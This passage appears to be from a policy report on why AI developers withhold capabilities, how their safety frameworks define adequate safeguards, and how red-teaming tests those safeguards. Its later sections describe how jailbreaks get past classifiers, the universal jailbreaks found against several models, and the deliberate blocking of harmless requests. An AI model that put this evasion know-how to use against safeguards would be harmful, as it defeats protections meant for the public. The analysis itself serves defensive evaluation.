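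*Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, is designed more carefully. It requires a live reading and a speaker match for professional clones, but for instant clones it relies only on the user's word that the speaker agreed. The paper lists this and the lack of a watermark as gaps.

Voice cloning is a strong example of substitution, because anyone OpenAI turned away could go elsewhere, often to a service with weaker checks. Those services already existed, though, so the case gives little support to the claim that withholding drove the market to them. OpenAI's restraint probably made little difference to determined scammers. It may have mattered more for people who would have tried cloning only if it were part of a product they already used, but nobody has measured that group.

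### Microsoft's VASA-1 and VibeVoice

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers described VASA-1, which turns one photo of a face and a recording of speech into a video of that face talking. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system ran at up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with a single graphics card, with a delay of 170 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live video call.

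Microsoft said it would release no demo, API, product or further technical details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with proper regulations, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool declines to release it*. Microsoft met little of the five-part test beyond naming the capability. Nobody can be certain how strangers will use a technology, and Microsoft did not say which regulations it meant or who would judge them.

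Microsoft had also already published much of the method behind VASA-1. Xu and colleagues described the architecture, the training data and many of the settings. Training took about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards, and a version trained on a tenth of the video clips still beat earlier systems on most measures. By November, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had built a similar system, JoyVASA, at the Chinese company JD Health, citing VASA-1's method for generating facial movement. They used LivePortrait, an existing system for animating portraits, in place of Microsoft's unreleased face model, and they released their code. JoyVASA may well be less convincing than VASA-1, but it shows that withholding the program while publishing the method delayed the release of a similar system by only months.

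Microsoft released a narrow version of VASA-1 to the public on 29 September 2025. Its *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 animated faces that users of the Copilot assistant could talk to, and Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reported that they ran on VASA-1. The faces were stylised so that nobody would mistake them for real people. Microsoft limited the feature to adults in three countries, capped daily use and did not let users upload photos.

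Microsoft removed the dangerous input, much as OpenAI had done with its preset voices, and the resulting product did not need the 2024 condition. Microsoft did not claim that the condition had been met. But the 2024 wording, read literally, ruled out any related product, so an outsider could fairly call this a broken commitment as well as a reasonable design.

Microsoft withdrew its speech model VibeVoice after releasing it openly on 25 August 2025. The model could generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers, and its terms of use prohibited impersonating people without their consent. Eleven days later, Microsoft disabled the code repository after finding people using the model in ways the company had not intended. In an early version of the notice, preserved in a copy of Microsoft's page (2025), the company said the repository would stay disabled "until we are confident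 that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

No open-weight model could ever meet that condition. Volunteers had already backed up the code, and Microsoft could not control what people did with their copies. Microsoft later dropped the "until" from its page for *VibeVoice* (2025), which now says only that the company has removed the speech-generation code. The new wording is more honest, but it made a temporary measure permanent, and Microsoft did not announce that the condition had gone.

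The withdrawal was also incomplete. In August 2026 the weights of the smaller speech model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, were still on Microsoft's own account at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a version of the larger one was available as Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*. Microsoft did learn something from the episode. When it released a real-time speech model that December, it supplied the voices in an encoded form, so that users could not simply add a recording of someone else's voice, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to get in touch.

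### Face search and Clearview AI

Face recognition covers two different abilities. One is checking whether a face matches a known photo, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The other is face search, which takes a photo of a stranger and looks for the same face among millions or billions of others. The big technology companies built face search but withheld it.

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a face recognition tool and withheld it because people might misuse it. In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. It did not specify the questions or who would decide that it had answered them. Google later offered approved media companies a tool that recognises only celebrities, another case of a developer selling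 a capability with the riskiest input removed.

Facebook had a working version too. Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that a Facebook engineer had shown it to colleagues in 2017. A phone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap spoke the name of the person he was looking at. Facebook never set a public condition for releasing the tool, so outsiders had nothing to check. In 2021 it shut down the feature that recognised people in users' photos and said it would delete more than a billion face templates.

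A start-up, Clearview AI, then offered the kind of face search they had withheld. In January 2020 Hill reported that it had collected more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without permission, and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it in the previous year. A police officer could upload a photo of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to where each picture had appeared. PimEyes, another face search site, was open to the general public.

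Face recognition is a better example of substitution than voice cloning. The companies with the most photos and some of the best researchers held the technology back, and a small company with fewer scruples released it instead. Google's restraint may have delayed that release by most of a decade, from 2011 to 2020.

That probably gives restraint too much credit, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011. In 2014 Facebook researchers published DeepFace, which was nearly as good as people at judging whether two photos showed the same person, and Google researchers followed with the more accurate FaceNet in 2015. Clearview derived its own algorithm from academic papers. The big companies therefore withheld face search while helping to publish the science behind it, and the first serious face search start-ups appeared within a few years of its publication. Restraint may have delayed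 face search by a few years, but it seems to have had more effect on scale, since neither Google nor Facebook offered it to billions of users.

Legal limits came later, from unexpected sources. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under a 2008 Illinois biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, though it could still sell to police outside Illinois. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of images to build face recognition databases. Google could have cited either as progress on its policy questions, but it had not said what would count as progress.

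### The limits on police sales

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on police use of their face recognition. Studies had found that several commercial systems made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin, and campaigners had spent two years pressing the companies to stop. IBM went further than a delay and left the general-purpose face recognition business altogether.

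| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No police use of its Rekognition face-matching service | No sales of face recognition to US police departments |
| Waiting for | One year, in the hope that Congress would pass rules | A national law grounded in human rights |
| Exceptions | Groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children | None announced |
| Later changes | Extended "until further notice" in May 2021 | Police ban added to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service in 2024 |

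Amazon's limit was the only one in these cases that began with a fixed period. It failed the five-part test at the next step because Amazon did not say what rules would be good enough or what it would do if Congress passed none. Congress did not pass any, and Amazon extended the one-year pause indefinitely. Microsoft's condition was easier to check because anyone can see whether a national law exists, although people could disagree about whether that law was grounded in human rights. Microsoft set no review date, so its restriction could last as long as Congress passed no such law.

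Both limits were still in force in 2025, and there was no national law. Some states had acted sooner, including Washington, which passed a law on government use of face recognition in March 2020 with Microsoft's support. But the condition Microsoft set three months later required a national law.

The limits on selling face recognition to police are narrower than they sound. Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling the technology to US police departments, so it gave up only future sales. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found a Justice Department record of an FBI project using Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon replied that this did not breach its moratorium, which covers police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition has many other functions. The reply was consistent with the moratorium's terms, but few people who read the 2020 headlines would have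 guessed that the FBI could still use Rekognition.

At least one customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which was the best-known police user of Rekognition, stopped using it after Amazon's announcement. Most police forces, however, had never depended on Amazon. They bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview, and none of these joined the moratorium. Because these rivals were already the established suppliers, two well-known companies stepping back could do little to reduce overall police use of face recognition. The moratoria could put pressure on Congress, but five years later that pressure had not produced a law.

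## How company safety frameworks define adequate safeguards

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google set their conditions for voice cloning and face recognition one product at a time, mostly after building the technology. Under a safety framework, a company instead decides which capabilities would be dangerous, and what it would do about them, before it has a finished model to sell. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with frameworks.

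OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this ability before release. If a model has it, OpenAI must protect the weights from theft, and must build safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

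The Critical threshold covers more harmful abilities, such as helping an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Four standards of adequacy

Other developers follow roughly the same steps but word the standard differently. The table compares OpenAI's text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

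| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" | Safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Evidence | Capability tests and a report on safeguards | A risk report every three to six months | Tests, threat modelling and, for the most dangerous capabilities, a safety case | Tests of refusals and of resistance to attack, and a published report |
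| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Outside review | Consults outside experts | Compulsory in narrow circumstances | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| If safeguards fall short | No release | Company weighs risks against benefits, with two exceptions | No general release | No release |

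OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm, but OpenAI did not quantify "sufficiently", although its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the standard "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger. It considered the kinds of misuse safeguard OpenAI had in mind fine, but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

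That criticism seems fair. OpenAI does give examples of safeguards and of ways to assess them, but the examples don't establish when the Safety Advisory Group should stop asking for more. Much depended on the phrase in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied it to the first model the company had rated Critical, for its hacking ability.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asks for a safety case once a model reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels". A safety case is an argument, which reviewers can assess, that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Reviewers can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, what other companies already offer, and how often people have attempted the relevant kind of misuse. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective,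 and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the people who judge whether safeguards are adequate. An outsider who disagreed with a release wouldn't know whom to contact at Google, whereas at Meta they could address a complaint to the Chief AI Officer. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed much of the April 2026 update but called its new governance section, which is a single paragraph, thin, and noted how much still depends on internal judgement.

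Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, though they rarely make it compulsory. The company must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and if the report's public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public-benefit mission, can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they see almost everything. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. A separate yearly review by an outside party checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

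Under their written frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Meta cannot release a model with inadequate safeguards. But a bad test result blocks release only if the people in charge conclude from it that the safeguards are inadequate. They can also order improvements and test again, or release the model to fewer people. Google, for example, can let a few trusted testers use a model before it has completed its usual assessment, provided an unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

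### From refusing to release to releasing with safeguards

OpenAI used to say it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would release models rated "High" if they had adequate safeguards. Fortune quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated its safety framework. Other specialists praised the framework's clearer categories and its attention to new dangers, such as models that evade their safeguards.

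Meta made a similar change a year later. Its first framework, from February 2025, labeled high-risk models "Do not release" and critical ones "Stop". In April 2026 these labels became "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as "more rigorous", which is partly right. The rules now cover more models, because the main test changed from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. But they also allow Meta to develop or deploy those models with mitigations.

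Meta relied on that provision within months. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated a model high-risk before safeguards and moderate-risk or lower after them, and Meta released it.

These changes replaced something close to a refusal to release capable models with a policy of withholding them until safeguards are adequate. That makes sense if the safeguards work. A company that could never release a capable model would have little reason to build safeguards for one. But the changes also shift the debate from what a model can do, which outsiders can often test themselves, to how well its safeguards work, which outsiders must judge more from what the company tells them.

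### Anthropic drops its promise to hold back

Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else was doing, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic kept the promise in the second version, from October 2024, but made the requirements less specific. It replaced lists of safeguards with descriptions of what they should achieve, and fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk compared with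 large numbers of users sharing a universal jailbreak.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The "strong argument" standard is part of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for two of its four thresholds (known chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned AI systems) but doesn't guarantee it.

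Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. In each report, it has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then hold back until its own precautions are at least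 as good overall. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that pauses loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The second is that nobody can yet describe in much detail the right tests and safeguards for future models, so fixed lists prove too rigid.

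The second reason supports a vaguer standard, but only the first explains why Anthropic should stop promising to meet the standard on its own. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before it had to choose between honoring it and keeping up with competitors. The timing has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise should say so early. But nobody will now find out whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise under pressure.

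After readers questioned the new text, Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Five days later it announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision did not stem from the policy. None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta each have one that does. Anthropic was therefore still willing to hold a model back after dropping the promise. But because the policy did not require the delay, it gave no condition for ending it.

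### If a rival releases first

Most of these companies measure capability against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a model's help with biology to that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares help with new biological weapons to that of the best AI models of 2023. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline helps keep gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed, because a model that crosses the threshold still crosses it even if rival models already have.

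OpenAI and Google consider competitors' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards must be. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google counts a rival's model as a reason to accept more risk if the model is publicly available, equally capable and less well protected. It may also protect a model's weights less strictly if other companies already offer similar capabilities with weaker security. Meta appears to have no equivalent clause.

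Anthropic also allows arguments based on comparisons with rivals, but makes them harder to use. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic relies even partly on such a comparison while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

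The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can use another. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and one blocks 99% of dangerous requests while the other blocks half. A determined attacker will use the second. If the first company keeps its model off the market until it blocks 99.9%, it protects hardly anyone from that attacker, and its honest customers go without or switch to the second company. The consumer voice-cloning market was already close to this situation when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine.

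Critics think the clauses will lower standards everywhere. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

The fear is that one company could release a model with weak safeguards, perhaps because it misjudged them, and a second could relax its own requirements in response. When the first company next reviewed its safeguards, it would find that its main rival's had become weaker too. This could happen without either company acting in bad faith. Each also decides for itself whether the other's model is comparable, and does so when it wants to launch its own.

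The harm these clauses do depends largely on which companies use them. They make no difference to a company with a clear lead, because it has no rival to cite, but a company a few months behind can nearly always cite one that released a similar capability first. This is less worrying if the companies that follow are few and careful, but the clauses give those companies the weakest obligations.

The case for the clauses also assumes that people who can't get the capability from one company will get it from another. Judging by Commey's figures, this is more plausible for state agencies than for opportunists, who may never find a substitute. A well-written clause would let a company relax only the safeguards that people can already avoid by going elsewhere. Anthropic's comes closest, because the company has to publish its reasoning. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's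 safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to implement, although it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

### Persuasion and the deep research model

A company can also resolve a concern by removing it from the framework. In early 2025 OpenAI's framework still covered persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, for example to swing an election. This was similar to the harm OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. In February OpenAI released its deep research model, which searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT but withheld it from the API because of this risk. Mass persuasion depends on automation, so withholding API access was sensible.

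On 15 April OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. Fortune reported that the company would stop testing models for this danger before release. Instead, it would use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations. The framework could therefore no longer require OpenAI to hold back the deep research model because of a persuasion result, though OpenAI could still decide separately whether to offer the model in the API.

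The new framework has five criteria for the dangers OpenAI tracks most closely: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is hard to measure and fits the last criterion badly, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously defended the change, saying persuasion is difficult to assess before release and less clear-cut than helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Meta uses very similar criteria and acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold too gradually to meet them, but says it deals with those elsewhere.

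Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming increasingly persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems, and that society could not be expected to cope on its own with an extremely persuasive AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, said it would be troubling if companies made risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up on" them.

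OpenAI may have been right that persuasion didn't belong beside biological weapons, but in principle it could have put persuasion on its framework's list of risks that need more research. Google also considers the research immature, but it keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation in its framework and labels it exploratory. Two months after withholding something because of persuasion risk, OpenAI changed its rules so that the risk no longer counted. Even if the change was justified, outsiders can't tell whether the model ever met the original condition for release.

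### What the companies settle in advance

These frameworks are most detailed about the beginning of the process. The companies describe the dangerous capabilities carefully, and all but Google say who makes the final decision. Those are two of the five parts of a checkable release condition. The descriptions of safeguards are more mixed. Anthropic, for example, has promised that its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as the first version it used, which sets a minimum but doesn't show that the minimum is enough.

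The four frameworks rarely set pass marks for safeguards, but Meta's gives some that it calls illustrative. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta says it may demand more where the danger is greater. These figures are the easiest to check in the four frameworks, but they are low. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions when jailbroken and still pass. Precise pass marks make it easier to hold a company to its commitments, but meeting them doesn't necessarily make a model safe.

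None of the four companies says how much risk is acceptable. Suppose *N* people a year seriously try to use a model for a biological attack, a share *b* of them get past the safeguards, and a share *s* of those then succeed because of the model's help. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *N* × *b* × *s*. With 1,000 attempts, safeguards that fail one time in 1,000, and a 1% chance of success after that, the result is 0.01, or one attack a century. If the safeguards failed one time in 10,000, it would be one attack every thousand years. Google's list of factors covers most of these terms, but none of the companies sets a limit on the result. Nobody can measure *s* with confidence, so a numerical limit might give a false impression of precision.

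Developers currently judge their own safety arguments. Anthropic thinks third parties, probably governments, should eventually decide which arguments are good enough, because developers may differ greatly on what counts as a strong one.

One advantage of precise rules is that lapses are easier to detect. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and reported several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months. But the company could identify the delay only because it had set a deadline. It would be much harder for anyone, inside or outside the company, to show that an argument had fallen slightly short of "strong".

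## How safeguards are tested before release

A company's main evidence that its safeguards are strong enough usually comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break them. The results are easy to misread, because a company may truthfully report that testers spent 1,000 hours on a model without fully breaking its safeguards, and a better-funded group may still break them within months.

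The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan how to keep testing after release, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check it.

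### Five layers

Refusal training stops people who simply ask for something harmful, but it fails when unusual wording keeps the model from treating a request as harmful. Such wording is often easy to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI got past some models' safeguards with techniques whose building blocks anyone could find in about 15 minutes of searching.

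Classifiers add a check that an attacker also has to get past. Anthropic's older classifiers examined requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. To save computing power, the final version screens all traffic with a check that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little computation, then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate classifier.

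A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Two attacks that got past the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less. Classifiers also cover only the subjects their developers trained them on, and they can't identify who is asking.

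Account-level monitoring catches patterns that no single request reveals. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. This takes away some of customers' privacy. Monitoring tends to detect misuse after it has happened, so it does little against harm that needs only one or two answers, and a banned user can try to open another account.

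Vetting users makes trusted access possible and bans harder to evade. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and exploit writing on Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to people it knows are legitimate. Vetting fails when someone borrows or steals an approved account, or when an approved user has bad intentions. It is also hard to test fully, because criminals can use methods that testers can't legally try. Clymer and colleagues propose that experts estimate how much those methods help criminals.

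Repairing safeguards quickly limits how long a breach lasts. In one example, a developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could plausibly afford them. Within three weeks of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that blocks one reported technique over 99% of the time. However, it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

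Developers need to know about jailbreaks to fix them, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them, mostly through programmes that bind researchers to secrecy. An exception is Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, which anyone can use without signing a secrecy agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

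### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. No cut-off perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories. It aims to block everything in the two most dangerous, which are "prohibited" work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing exploits. It also blocks a large share of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and occasionally blocks ordinary work such as debugging.

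Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier scores each request, and the scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless requests and 4 for dangerous ones. If the developer blocks every request that scores above a cut-off *c*, the classifier misses a share Φ(*c* − 4) of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks a share 1 − Φ(*c*) of the harmless ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

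| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Missed if a jailbreak lowers dangerous scores by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 159 | 500 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 23 | 159 |
| 1 | 158,500 | 1 | 23 |

Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 blocks about 160 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it catches. Lowering it from 2 to 1 blocks more than 6,000 harmless requests for each extra dangerous one. The lowest cut-off is useful mainly if someone finds a jailbreak that makes every dangerous request look slightly safer, and otherwise seems hard to justify. With such a jailbreak, half of the dangerous requests get through at a cut-off of 3, but only about 2% do at a cut-off of 1, because the wider margin means that a small jailbreak mostly lets through requests that were harmless anyway.

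The margin inconveniences users less if a fallback model answers the blocked requests, but false alarms still affect particular groups, such as people defending computer systems. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and a model that refuses a legitimate request has failed too. How many false alarms a developer accepts depends partly on how much it is trying to block. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would have refused 0.05% of requests. Fable 5's much broader blocks triggered in just under 5% of sessions, although a session can contain many requests.

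### What red-teaming can establish

Testers can prove that a safeguard is breakable by breaking it, but if none of them succeed, the result only puts an upper limit on how easy breaking it is likely to be.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/*T*, or about 3/*T*. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, roughly the effort in Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, the upper bound is about 3 per 1,000 hours.

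At a rate of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, a group with 10,000 hours, or about five people working full-time for a year, would expect to find 30. The true rate may be far lower, but even a much lower rate leaves a serious risk. At 0.1 per 1,000 hours, testers would have a 90% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, but the group would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the group had no more than a 5% chance of finding one, a developer would need almost 600,000 hours of testing without a single universal jailbreak, which would take nearly 300 people a year.

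Cunningham and colleagues report about 1,736 hours of testing on their final system. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.7 such jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, answered more than five of the eight.

The bound also assumes that an hour of testing is equally useful whoever does it. That assumption failed for an earlier version of the same system. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

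Attackers also learn from their failures, so their success rate may rise as they work. If one team's rate grew in proportion to the hours it had spent, finding nothing in the first 1,000 hours would be consistent with up to 300 expected successes in 10,000 hours, instead of 30 at a constant rate. Attackers can share what they find, so one success may be enough for all of them. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a real attacker may lose time to account bans that testers don't face, and the developer may repair a weakness before anyone uses it for harm.

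Red-teaming is better at comparing safeguards than at certifying them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

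These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had given help with cyberattacks in response to a universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's test, which covered only certain attacks, but it does show that the test's results were not proof of safety.

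### Turning test results into a safety case

A developer that knows how long its safeguards take to break still has to decide whether that is long enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this problem as choosing what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability safety cases, which argue that a model can't do something dangerous, from those based on safeguards against misuse. A developer that has withheld a model because of its capabilities can't make an inability case for it. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, show what a safety case based on safeguards could look like.

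Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Testers try to get the answers, and the developer records how long they spend evading safeguards. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team estimates by trying to evade the identity checks. The testers earn more if they succeed, and should have no stake in the developer that would give them a reason to fail.

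The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the average harm from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours. If an attacker using an unprotected model completes *Q* useful requests an hour, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) hours with them, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time measured in the tests. In this calculation, safeguards work by slowing attackers down until more of them give up. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the AI model didn't exist from the result, and compares the remainder with a limit set in advance.

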